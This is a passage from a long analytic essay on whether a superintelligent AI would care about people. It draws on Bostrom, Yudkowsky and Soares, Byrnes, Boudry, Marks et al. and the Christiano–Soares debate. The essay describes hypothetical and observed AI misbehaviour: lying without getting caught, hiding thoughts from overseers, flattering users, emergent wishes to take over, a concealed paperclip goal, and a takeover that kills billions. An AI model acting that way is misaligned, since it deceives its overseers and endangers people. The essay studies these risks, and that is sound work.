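Discussions of the thesis often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a superintelligence could have a bad goal, that a bad goal is as easy to produce as a good one, and that a bad goal is likely.

We can show that a bad goal is possible by describing a machine that could have one and finding no contradiction in the description. Bostrom and Armstrong have done this about as well as anyone could without building the machine.

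The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that bad goals are as easy to produce as good ones. Showing that would require knowing how developers' methods work in practice. Arbital distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is only the claim that some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be defective or inefficient. If rich aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations. The strong form implies nothing about what researchers would want to build, as Arbital explicitly says, or about what their training methods tend to produce.

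In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for halting the development of superintelligence. They are among the most pessimistic people in this debate, but they make the same concession. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book, they imagine a superintelligence that cares only about making tiny titanium cubes, and say we can't infer anything from its possibility about how hard it is to create an AI with any particular goal.

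Bostrom said in 2012 that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That seems right if programmers have to write the goal down, but less clearly so for a language model, which begins by imitating human writing. Developers get something resembling human attitudes with almost no extra work, and might find it quite hard to train a model to care only about counting sand.

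To show that a bad goal is likely, we would also need to know what developers will try to do and which of their mistakes they will catch. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives a useful way to think about part of this. Training tends to keep a pattern of thought if it leads to behaviour that training rewards, but the result also depends on how readily the pattern arises. Suppose one model wants to help its users and another wants high ratings. Both may give the same highly rated answers, so selecting for high ratings would not favour either model. A prediction would then have to rest on which motive a network is more likely to form, which the orthogonality thesis does not address.

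The thesis does justify some caution. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets it as only the claim that intelligence "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal, such as human welfare. On that reading, someone about to release a very capable AI shouldn't be extremely confident that it is safe just because it is intelligent.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Dung says in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a critic of the thesis would have to show that an agent needs certain goals to have or learn certain abilities. Heylighen argues something like this about living things, saying that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Dung thinks current AI research gives some reason to believe machines are different.

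His evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. He says that developers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, even a pointless one. Systems that play video games often find a trick that earns points without playing the game as its designers intended, and some have gone round in circles indefinitely because that earned points. The methods used to train superhuman players can also train a system to circle with superhuman skill. If the reward function supplies the system's goal, then goals and skill vary independently in these systems, as the thesis says they can.

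Dung qualifies this argument. Rewards must not be too rare, or the system will have nothing to learn from. More importantly, he leaves open whether developers could use just any reward to train a system that handles a wide range of complicated real-world tasks, as a superintelligence would. Perhaps only a few kinds of reward can produce such general ability, and those might limit which goals the system acquires. The argument may also not extend beyond reinforcement learning, since some philosophers deny that a system trained only to copy examples has goals at all.

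I would be more worried about the assumption that the reward function determines the system's final goal.

It makes Dung's conclusion less pessimistic than it sounds, because developers who managed to write a good reward function would get a good AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers wouldn't get a good AI even with a good reward function.

### Why training might not instil the goal it rewards

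The fourth chapter of their book is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", and a supplement to it, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, explains the idea with squirrels. Natural selection favoured squirrels that left more offspring. A squirrel could in theory want offspring and store nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring, but it would have to understand winter, food and mating. The ancestors of squirrels had to get through the winter long before any of them could have understood all that, so evolution produced an urge to hide nuts instead. The urge worked well enough, even though squirrels in a handful of studies failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they had hidden, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were.

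Humans acquired a taste for sugar in much the same way. Sweet food was usually nourishing, and a liking for sweetness could evolve more easily than a concern for nutrition. Then we invented junk food, which is sweet but not nourishing. Soares said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became a big one when technology improved.

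Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, strengthens whatever most readily improves the score. Developers may want a model to help people, but the examples they use rarely distinguish helping people from getting them to say they were helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think current models have picked up something like an urge to flatter, which does the most harm to users at risk of psychosis. A superintelligence would have many more ways to satisfy its urges than a chatbot, and the best ones might not involve people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction as a side effect.

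A common objection is that evolution is the wrong comparison. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model is more like breeding animals. A breeder has a trait in mind, checks each generation and changes course if the animals are turning out badly, whereas nobody was checking whether early humans cared about nutrition. Similarly, developers who notice that a model flatters people can train it not to. Breeding is a better analogy than evolution, but breeders can select only for what they can observe. People who bred dogs for flat faces also unintentionally gave them breathing problems.

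In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character called Simplicia says that experience flatly contradicts the idea that you can't train for something and get it. Developers train systems for very specific tasks all the time, and the systems do them. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, because they are worried about what a system will do when its circumstances no longer resemble its training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that systems sometimes carry the wrong goal into new surroundings, but says that no known example comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems. In one of them, an agent collected keys and ignored the chests, a mistake that any current language model could explain.

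The tractor experiment showed that being able to explain a mistake doesn't imply being motivated to avoid it. Still, the paper is right that the known failures are small, and we can't learn from an analogy how much larger they will become. Our taste for sugar is only one of evolution's proxies. Parental love is another, and it has survived contraception and fast food. If training gave an AI a concern for people, we might not mind that its developers had been aiming at something slightly different. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reason to expect some gap between what developers reward and what an AI ends up wanting, but much less reason to think that the gap would leave the AI without concern for people.

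### Byrnes's two explanations of competence

Byrnes (2026) writes *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) as a conversation with an optimist, who points out that humans and language models are the only minds we have encountered, and that hardly any of them are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes agrees that ruthlessness would be strange in an object picked at random. But a superintelligence would be able to run an innovative company for years without help, or invent a new science. A machine that acted at random would never do these things, so something must explain how a superintelligence finds the right actions.

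Byrnes thinks that only two explanations of an AI's abilities work in practice. It may imitate people who already know what to do, or it may have an aim and search for actions that will achieve it. He calls the second method consequentialism, though the word usually names a moral theory. He thinks that language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, and that this keeps them from being ruthless, since most of the people they imitate are not. But an imitator can't go far beyond the people it learned from, so he concludes that a superintelligence would have to rely on search.

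A system that searches for the most effective way to achieve an aim will disregard harm to people unless it is designed not to. It will use any method its designers forgot to rule out. If its aim is to make a person happy, it may consider drugging them by force. If its designers penalise it for lying, it may learn to lie without getting caught. Byrnes says that anyone who built such systems before language models became dominant will recognise this pattern.

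He does not claim that today's language models will kill everyone. He separates himself from a larger group of worried researchers, who might put the chance of human extinction from AI somewhere between 5% and 50% but don't think that current methods lead to ruthlessness. He thinks there is probably a way to build a powerful and kind machine, because evolution gave humans social instincts, but he says nobody knows how to do the same for an AI.

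### Objections to Byrnes's premise

One reader asked for the argument that there are only two explanations. Byrnes replied that if another approach could plausibly lead to superintelligence, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This answer is weak because Byrnes himself expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet.

The two explanations can also be combined, which is a more serious problem. People built civilisation by searching for ways to get what they want, yet most of them are not ruthless. Several readers suggested that a language model could likewise start with motives learned from human writing and get better at pursuing them without becoming ruthless. One thought it more than 50% likely that training a model to have a good character, and continuing that training as it learned, would produce nice AIs. That reader was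 more nervous about superintelligence but thought the approach might work there too.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world inside for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they invent new sciences as humans have done since 30,000 BC. He thinks present language models could never do it. To succeed, they would have to keep changing their own weights to retain what they had discovered, and have some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would pile up. If they had a reliable test, it would act as an objective and shape them more and more over the centuries, until it had diluted away the decency they had absorbed from human writing.

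This is his best argument, but it moves too quickly from a test for ideas to a ruthless objective. A scientist whose experiment fails learns that her theory is wrong, but she doesn't love her children any less. The orthogonality thesis implies that a machine could likewise keep improving its knowledge without changing its final goals. Byrnes could reply that a network stores both in the same weights, so changing one may disturb the other. That may well happen, but researchers would have to test it. Developers also don't have to seal the box. One reader proposed that they continue the character training throughout, and that the models judge new lessons by the values they already have, as people do.

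Another reader doubted that an AI would gain from being ruthless. He said that if he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could, he would end up with fewer close friends, and an AI's overseers will be able to watch it far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes thinks that most of us find deception tiring because we aren't sociopaths, but that a superintelligence could work out what its overseers were looking for and do it whenever they might be watching. If they found a way to read its thoughts and punished the bad ones, they might only teach it to hide those thoughts.

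### New mathematics and heavier reinforcement learning

Byrnes's premise is also a claim about existing systems, and it may be going out of date. A reader pointed out that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, so earlier research on where models get their abilities may not apply for much longer. Byrnes replies that computing power is a poor guide to where those abilities come from, because a company could use more of it on reinforcement learning than on imitation and still produce a model that got most of its ability from imitation.

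He names three results that would confuse him, though he warns that they might not change his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model from scratch by reinforcement learning, without any imitation, and it was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning changed a model so much that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language, and the model still wasn't ruthless. He might be confused if a model produced results that it would have had only about a one in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of reaching before reinforcement learning, however cleverly anyone sampled its answers.

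Mathematics is a natural place to look for the last of these. A program can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for proving things that no human has shown it how to prove. But the model might have found a new proof by combining human methods in a way it could already have managed before reinforcement learning, given enough attempts. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the earlier version of the model too. Without that comparison, a company's announcement of a new proof shows little about where the ability came from. If neither a proof-checking program nor independent mathematicians have confirmed the proof, the announcement isn't yet good evidence that the model has the ability either.

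Even a confirmed proof that met Byrnes's standard would leave two questions open. His example of what imitators can't do is inventing the whole of linear algebra, with all its interlocking concepts, before anyone had thought of it. Proving a theorem in an established field is a smaller achievement. A proof is also no evidence of whether the model that found it is ruthless. Byrnes doesn't object to ruthless machines playing chess and designing chips, where they have few chances to hurt anyone. To count against his view, the model would also have to treat people decently when it could gain by doing otherwise.

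Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of Llama and Tulu 3 gives some reason not to assume that a model will stay decent because it began by imitating people. It doesn't support the view that a model will become ruthless either, since one of the two turned out well.

### Whether it matters if a machine wants anything

All these arguments refer to what an AI would want. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI wants an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. They don't mean that it has human-style desires or feelings.

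An essay in *The Hinternet*, an online magazine, calls this a retreat. It argues that AI "enthusiasts" used to predict that machines would develop malign intentions, and now say it makes no difference whether machines have intentions at all. When Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, they leave the question to "you and your dictionary". The essay objects that it "matters predictively" whether an AI is conscious and whether it wants anything, and that much of their argument makes sense only if machines are going to become conscious.

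The word "wants" can mislead, as the chess program Stockfish shows. Saying that Stockfish wants to win predicts its moves quite well. But it would do nothing to stop you from tipping over the board, whereas a person who badly wanted to win would at least object. Stockfish plans very well within the game but has no representation of anything outside it, so anyone who imagines a human competitor will expect persistence and cunning that it doesn't have.

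A machine that felt nothing could still notice the hand approaching the board and try to stop it, if it had learned about hands and been trained to deal with interruptions. Stockfish's failure to do so therefore doesn't show that consciousness is what it lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that their definition already covers this, because Stockfish anticipates obstacles only within the game, while AI companies are trying to build agents that anticipate them everywhere. Consciousness might still matter when predicting whether a machine would be kind. If people are kind partly because they feel something when others suffer, a machine that felt nothing would lack one of the usual reasons to be kind.

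The behavioural definition also makes the pessimists' case harder to establish, because a system can work out how to bring about an outcome without steering towards it. A system that excels at identifying which action would produce the most paperclips may be just as good at doing so for staples, and may have no tendency to make either. This is a reason not to assume that every capable AI will pursue something. But the absence of goals offers limited protection. Armstrong's oracle had no goals either, and it became dangerous as soon as someone attached it to an agent that had them.

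## The view that an AI could be kind even if there are no moral facts

If there are no moral facts, a machine can't come to care about people by discovering that it ought to, but it might still come to care in some of the ways that people did. Biologists and game theorists have explained a good deal of human altruism by causes that don't depend on moral facts, so whether an AI would come to care depends on which of those causes it would share.

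### Kinship

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. His rule is that a tendency to help will spread if *rB* > *C*. *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, *C* is the number the helper gives up, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Selection therefore favours an animal giving up one offspring so that her sister can raise three more, since half of three is more than one. A cousin would have to gain more than eight for selection to favour the same sacrifice.

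A person and a computer program share no genes, so Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect an AI to make sacrifices for us. Identical copies of an AI would be as closely related as possible, so if they evolved by blind selection, they would tend to help one another whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost.

But the rule only predicts which motives will spread, not what those motives are about. A mother doesn't love her son because he carries half her genes, and people also adopt unrelated children and look after cats. Evolution gave us a tendency to love small, helpless creatures in our care. These were usually our relatives, but the tendency extends to other creatures too. An AI could have a motive like that without having any relatives, though something other than kinship would have to produce it.

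### Reciprocity

Unrelated people also help each other, and the usual explanation starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Repeating the game changes this. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one, which depends on how likely another round is and how much the player cares about the future. Suppose your opponent cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again. If you always cooperate, your weighted total is 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). If you defect, you get 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1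 − *w*) + *w*, or *w* ≥ 1/2. Against a more forgiving opponent who simply copies your last move, *w* must be at least 2/3, because otherwise you would do better by defecting every other round.

Neither player has to care about the other. Among humans, though, the same pressures seem to have produced real caring. The essay *Niceness is unnatural* points out that people can often tell when someone wants a deal but doesn't care about them, and that such people do worse. It is therefore useful to care about others in a way they can check, at least in human society as it is now.

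An AI that needed people to run power stations and make chips would have the same reason to cooperate. But the calculation assumes that a player who has been cheated can still retaliate. Suppose the AI could defect in a way that removed us from the game, and could then earn *x* points a round on its own. Cooperating would be at least as good for it as defecting only if *w* were at least 2/(5 − *x*). If *x* is 1, the threshold is 1/2, as before. If *x* is 2, it rises to 2/3. If *x* is 3, the AI does as well without us as with us, so we have nothing to withhold. The threshold is then 1, and no player who discounts the future at all will cooperate.

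All this assumes that the AI can get rid of us without risk to itself. If the attempt might fail, and people would then shut the AI down, it could have good reason to keep cooperating. Reciprocity therefore gives us some reason to expect good conduct from an AI that is unsure of winning, but very little if the AI is confident it would succeed.

Some people hope that trade would protect us even then. According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic, but says it assumes that everyone's labour will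 continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after people invented cars, but that work wasn't always worth the price of their hay. A superintelligence might likewise get more from our land and sunlight than from anything we could make with them.

### Living alongside a stronger species

There is also an ecological argument that an AI whose goals conflicted with ours would most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves, in turn, find rodents more easily when the monkeys are around. Humans avoid jellyfish, mostly ignore plankton, and protect bees because they pollinate crops. Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid one or strike a bargain. On this argument, an AI's superior ability is not in itself a reason to expect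 it to exterminate us.

That much seems right, but counting peaceful relationships between species is misleading. The count leaves out the species we wiped out, and many of the rest survive because they don't use anything we want. Where people wanted the land under a rainforest, they destroyed a great many plants and animals without any ill will, a point conceded in the argument. Leaving a rival alone may also bring losses every year, while destroying it brings them only once, and an AI could expect to exist for a very long time.

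### Whether AI development breeds selfishness

Evolution made humans both cruel and kind, and some people worry that it will make AIs only cruel. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AIs could become selfish. He thinks natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that AI development lacks the special conditions in which it produces altruism. He also thinks natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because competition will weaken the safety measures that might otherwise keep selection in check. "Selfish" here describes conduct. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses the word for traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, whatever the AI believes it is doing.

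In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that selection comes in different forms. Natural selection requires variation between individuals, inheritance of traits, and differences in survival that depend on those traits. In his own summary of the paper, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) agrees that AI models meet all three conditions. But dogs meet them too, and most dogs are friendly because people refuse to breed from dogs that bite them. He thinks only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. AI models are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

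Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to undo this. Boudry answers that ruthless companies don't necessarily make ruthless products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. Even a hostile government would not want a weapon that might turn on its owner. But he agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs would be dangerous if people let them compete to survive and reproduce. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry finds it strange that pessimists neglect natural selection, which is known to produce selfish creatures and works as well in computers as in animals. He thinks their usual argument, from instrumental convergence, rests on more doubtful assumptions.

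The comparison with domestication is a good one, but breeders can select only for what they can observe, as with the flat-faced dogs. Airlines can spot their failures more easily than AI companies can, because everyone notices a plane crash, while someone whose chatbot flatters him may be satisfied with it.

Even if Boudry and Friederich are entirely right, their argument gives no reason to expect an AI to be kind. It removes one reason to expect hostility, but an AI could, like the paperclip maker, be dangerous without being selfish in the way evolved animals are.

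### Character learned from human writing

A language model has a source of kindness in its training data, which includes an enormous amount of writing by people who cared about one another. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe how a model might take on a human-like character. They compare a language model to an author. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story, the model has to represent what David wants and what someone like him would do. By the end of pretraining, it can portray a vast range of characters, including real people and fictional robots. On their account, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to and whose traits largely determine how the system behaves.

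Some of the best evidence comes from models that researchers trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The models also began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world, though nothing in the code taught them this. A person who secretly sabotages your software is more likely than most people to be malicious, and the models seem to have drawn the same inference about the Assistant. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. Another group found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that drove this kind of change, and the same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters.

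An AI could learn kindness from human writing even if there are no moral facts. Over a very long time, evolution shaped human character through kinship and reciprocity. People described that character in their letters and novels, and a model trained on this writing might acquire something similar without evolving itself. Models sometimes copy people too literally. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as if it were human.

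However, the training text also includes writing about murderers and tyrants, whom a model must be able to portray, and many stories about dangerous machines. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about keeping its secret goal hidden, the model gave the goal as making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded such a goal. More likely, the model had learned that the Assistant was an AI and that AIs in stories often want to make paperclips. They recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. They also warn that a human-like character might resent bad treatment, whether or not it can feel anything.

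The essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* makes the much stronger claim that any superintelligence descended from language models would have human values built into its structure. Its reason is that nobody has described how training could erase those values and leave the model's abilities intact. But training could select a different character without erasing the model's knowledge of kindness, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without forgetting what kindness is.

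Marks and colleagues are much more cautious. They don't know whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system does. The network may have no aims of its own and simply calculate what the Assistant would do, or it may pursue its own aims by playing the Assistant. They also think the answer might change as training methods do, and Byrnes thinks heavier reinforcement learning would gradually replace what a model had learned by imitation. So inheritance is a good explanation of why today's assistants often seem human, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that might get most of its abilities another way.

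### Maternal instincts as a design

According to Rafizadeh, Hinton wants engineers to deliberately build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would value people's well-being even though they were far less capable than it. Hinton was not predicting that machines would turn out to be caring.

Motherhood is a sensible model for a kind AI because a mother looks after her newborn even though it can't repay or punish her. But human mothers evolved that love through kin selection, so engineers would have to produce it by some other means, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how. Training an AI to imitate what mothers have written might help, but it might also produce a machine that can describe a mother's love without having anything like it.

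Engineers would also have to decide which features of maternal love to copy. A bear who risks her life for her cubs may kill a hiker who comes too close to them, and an AI devoted to its own users might be just as dangerous to everyone else. Parents also overrule small children for their own good. Children grow up and make their own decisions, but we might never catch up with a superintelligence.

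### Sparing a little sunlight

Some people think we would be safe even if none of these causes worked very well and an AI cared about us only slightly or not at all. They argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would not need Earth. Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, and Earth would then go dark unless the AI left a gap in them.

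The gap would let through only a tiny share of the Sun's output. At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d* (about 150 million kilometres), sunlight is spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth, with a radius *R* of about 6,400 kilometres, blocks a disc with an area of π*R*². It therefore intercepts *R*²/4*d*² of the Sun's output, or roughly 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky attributes to the businessman Bernard Arnault would be $77. But Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would also have to want to, and Yudkowsky says the same of a superintelligence.

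Readers objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and that we would only be asking the AI to let us keep something we already had. One reader proposed a different comparison, in which Arnault takes over your company, which used to earn you $77 a year, and makes it vastly more profitable. You ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you don't starve. He would probably agree, but only because he cares at least a little whether people starve, and Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that doesn't care at all.

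An AI that spared us would also give up more than sunlight. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that living things contain a lot of energy. He recalls, though he hasn't checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The extra energy might let an AI launch its spacecraft sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range. An AI would also start out on Earth, and for a while Earth's resources would be nearly all it had, so sparing us would take a larger share of its resources at the beginning than at any later time.

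### Christiano and Soares on slight caring

If sparing us took few of an AI's resources, it would need to care about us only slightly to do so. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks this is quite likely, and argued about it with Soares in the comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano defines kindness narrowly, as caring whether weaker agents that already exist get what they want. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we know of, and he thinks they would collectively devote well over a millionth of their resources to this. To him, Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to think there was a 90% chance that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. He wanted to know why they expected AIs to be a million times less kind than we are.

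Someone might object that every species mistakes its own peculiarities for universal traits, as humans would if they expected all intelligent beings to enjoy ice cream. Christiano answers that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind, so we aren't asking merely because we happen to be kind ourselves. He also thinks minds like ours have many untidy preferences, and the more a mind has, the more likely at least one of them is kind.

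By Christiano's account, Yudkowsky traces human kindness to about ten accidents of our history, such as needing to trade favours and using empathy to predict other people's behaviour. Yudkowsky concludes that aliens would probably not be kind and that AIs almost certainly would not. Christiano argues instead that if ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have their own assortment of such things. He thinks AIs already have some, because developers train them to imitate people and reward them for treating people well. He would accept a probability of 50% or somewhat less that an AI would be slightly kind, but thinks a probability near zero is absurd.

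Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped our motives mostly before our ancestors became very intelligent, and it might have removed our kindness if it had continued long enough afterwards. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so they might remove any similar kindness from the AI. Christiano thinks this would happen only if being kind put the AI at a disadvantage during training.

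Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could give the fish what they wanted in a way that eventually led them to understand friendship. An AI might likewise care about us and still prefer to turn us into something else. "Satisfying someone's preferences" can also mean many things. For example, an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

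Christiano thought this made kindness sound much harder than it is. He argued that people usually change their approach when the person they are trying to help hates it, and that an AI that consulted us would learn that we didn't want it to kill us. Soares replied that people's wishes are inconsistent, so they might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would never have chosen. But he became slightly more inclined to think that an AI with haphazard goals would keep people alive and alter them, and gave this at least a 1 in 1,000 chance.

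Oliver Habryka, another participant, thought kindness might not survive long reflection. A mind might eventually decide to care about better beings it could create instead of those that happened to exist. Someone answered that a kind AI would foresee this and avoid it, much as Sekatskaya expects us to refuse the Psychopathy Pill. Habryka replied that the process need not seem horrifying to the mind going through it. Many people have reached moral views that appal others through steps that each seemed reasonable to them.

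Christiano has the stronger argument about probability, because nobody has evidence that would justify near certainty that a trained system won't care about us even slightly. But humans are only one example, and how much we can learn about AIs from them depends on what the two have in common. Human kindness is a fair guide to an AI that gets its motives from human writing, but we have little reason to expect an AI to resemble us if it gets them mainly from rewards for succeeding at tasks.

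### Whether slight caring would survive competition

Even if some of the first powerful AIs cared about us slightly, competition might eliminate them. AIs may build other AIs, and those that are better at seizing resources will leave more successors. After many generations, the survivors might be the ones that devoted no resources to humans.

How quickly this would happen depends on how much growth the AIs give up to be kind. Suppose one line of AIs gives up 4.5 parts in ten billion of its growth each generation to keep Earth in sunlight. After a million generations, it would be only about 0.05% smaller than an otherwise identical rival, which supports Christiano's claim that the selection pressure against very slight kindness is trivial. But if sparing people meant giving up 1% of growth each generation, the kind AIs would be half the size of their rivals after about 70 generations, and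 less than a twenty-thousandth of the size after a thousand. The higher figure is more plausible early on, while the AIs are competing for resources on Earth, and a small delay then might decide which of them wins.

Superintelligent AIs might agree to stop competing, since they would all lose by fighting over resources they could share. Or a patient AI might compete as ruthlessly as the others and put off being kind until it had won. That would preserve its kindness, but people would benefit only if they survived the competition.

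### What slight caring would get us

A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice as much sunlight as Earth receives, so an AI that devoted that much to us could leave our planet as it is. A trillionth is only about 1/450 of the sunlight Earth receives. That is still about 20 times the energy humanity now uses, enough for an AI to keep everyone alive in artificial habitats, but not enough to keep the oceans and forests going. Christiano doesn't think humans would have to die if an AI was a billionth kind. At a trillionth, he takes more seriously the possibility that it would store a record of our brains and run copies of us later. Soares says most people he meets would call that death.

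Having enough energy would not guarantee us a good life. One reader of the exchange said he loathed factory farming and would spend much of his money to end it, but wouldn't mind at all if there were no chickens in the future. An AI that felt about us as he does about chickens would not torture us, but it might let us die out. It might also keep us as we keep pets, comfortable but with no say in what happened to the world.

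Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why an AI with a trace of kindness might not also have a trace of spite, or enjoy having power over others. He thought he might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on all such motives at once. Christiano answered that he was disputing only the idea that an AI would have no feelings about us, and had never claimed that those feelings would all be friendly. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and he thinks that letting AI take over would probably be a mistake even if it didn't.

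## The view that an AI's conduct cannot be derived in advance

Christiano and Soares argued about how kind an advanced AI would be without having one to examine. Some people think nobody in that position should be confident of any answer. They doubt that anyone can make a first-principles prediction of how an AI will treat people, which means working it out from general premises about minds and goals, without observing that AI or others like it. They don't claim that AIs behave at random, or that prediction will always be impossible.

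### Philosophical and technical arguments

Most arguments about superintelligence are philosophical. Their premises concern what goals, reasons and agents are, and nobody can establish them just by running a program. Häggström analysed the concept of a final goal when he argued that an AI with only one goal must judge every other goal by it. Yudkowsky and Soares argued by analogy, comparing trained AIs to squirrels, and Byrnes used a thought experiment about language models sealed in a box.

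Technical arguments rely on proof or measurement. In a proof, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and other people can check each step. For example, the calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma proves that cooperation can be in the players' interest when they care enough about later rounds, but not that people and a superintelligence would be playing that game. Formal results on power-seeking have the same limitation, since they cover only agents that fit their definitions. Measurements record what a system did. Brazilek and colleagues counted how often nine models drove over animals, and anyone who doubts the count can repeat the experiment. But we can't infer from the count what a far more capable model would do with a real tractor.

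Applying either kind of result to a superintelligence requires an argument that the cases are relevantly alike, and that argument usually depends on philosophy. Philosophers disagree about basic questions here, such as whether AIs have goals at all. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne tell their critics that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals quite literally, and they cite an argument that current language models already have beliefs, desires and intentions. Heylighen thinks language models have no goals of their own. The two sides could agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it has goals.

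### When a philosophical argument deserves confidence

Philosophical arguments are most reliable about what is possible. Bostrom's and Armstrong's case that a superintelligence could want only paperclips is a good example.

Theoretical arguments are less reliable about what will actually happen than about what is possible. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) explains why by considering how much a superintelligence could discover just by thinking. Even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, he says, it could not deduce that human bodies use DNA. It might deduce that something like DNA was possible, but evolution could have gone differently, so it would have to look. People could find public-key cryptography mostly by thinking, however, because this new phenomenon was already implicit in existing ideas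 about computation.

An AI's character seems to be more like the body, which people have to study by observation, than like cryptography, which they can largely work out by reasoning. It depends on the training text, which answers the developers rewarded, and many other details that could have been different. A philosopher can describe several characters that training might produce, but would have to examine the trained model to find out which one it produced.

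An argument can also seem purely conceptual when it depends on a factual assumption. For example, the argument that machines will improve without limit because each can build a better one assumes that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first improvement adds 10% of the original machine's ability, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Every machine is better than the last, but none is ever 20% better than the original. Whether improvements shrink like this is an engineering question, which we can't answer by thinking about the word "intelligence". *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that leading philosophers have defended rapid self-improvement using assumptions about growth that they have not adequately supported.

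Analogies are reliable only if the two things behave as they do for the same reasons. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. People who expect an AI to be ambitious or grateful because humans are may be making the same mistake. But a language model learns from human writing, so comparing it with people is more reasonable than comparing the monster with them.

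### Bostrom's three routes to a prediction

Bostrom argued that minds could have almost any goal, but he also suggested three ways to predict a superintelligence's motives.

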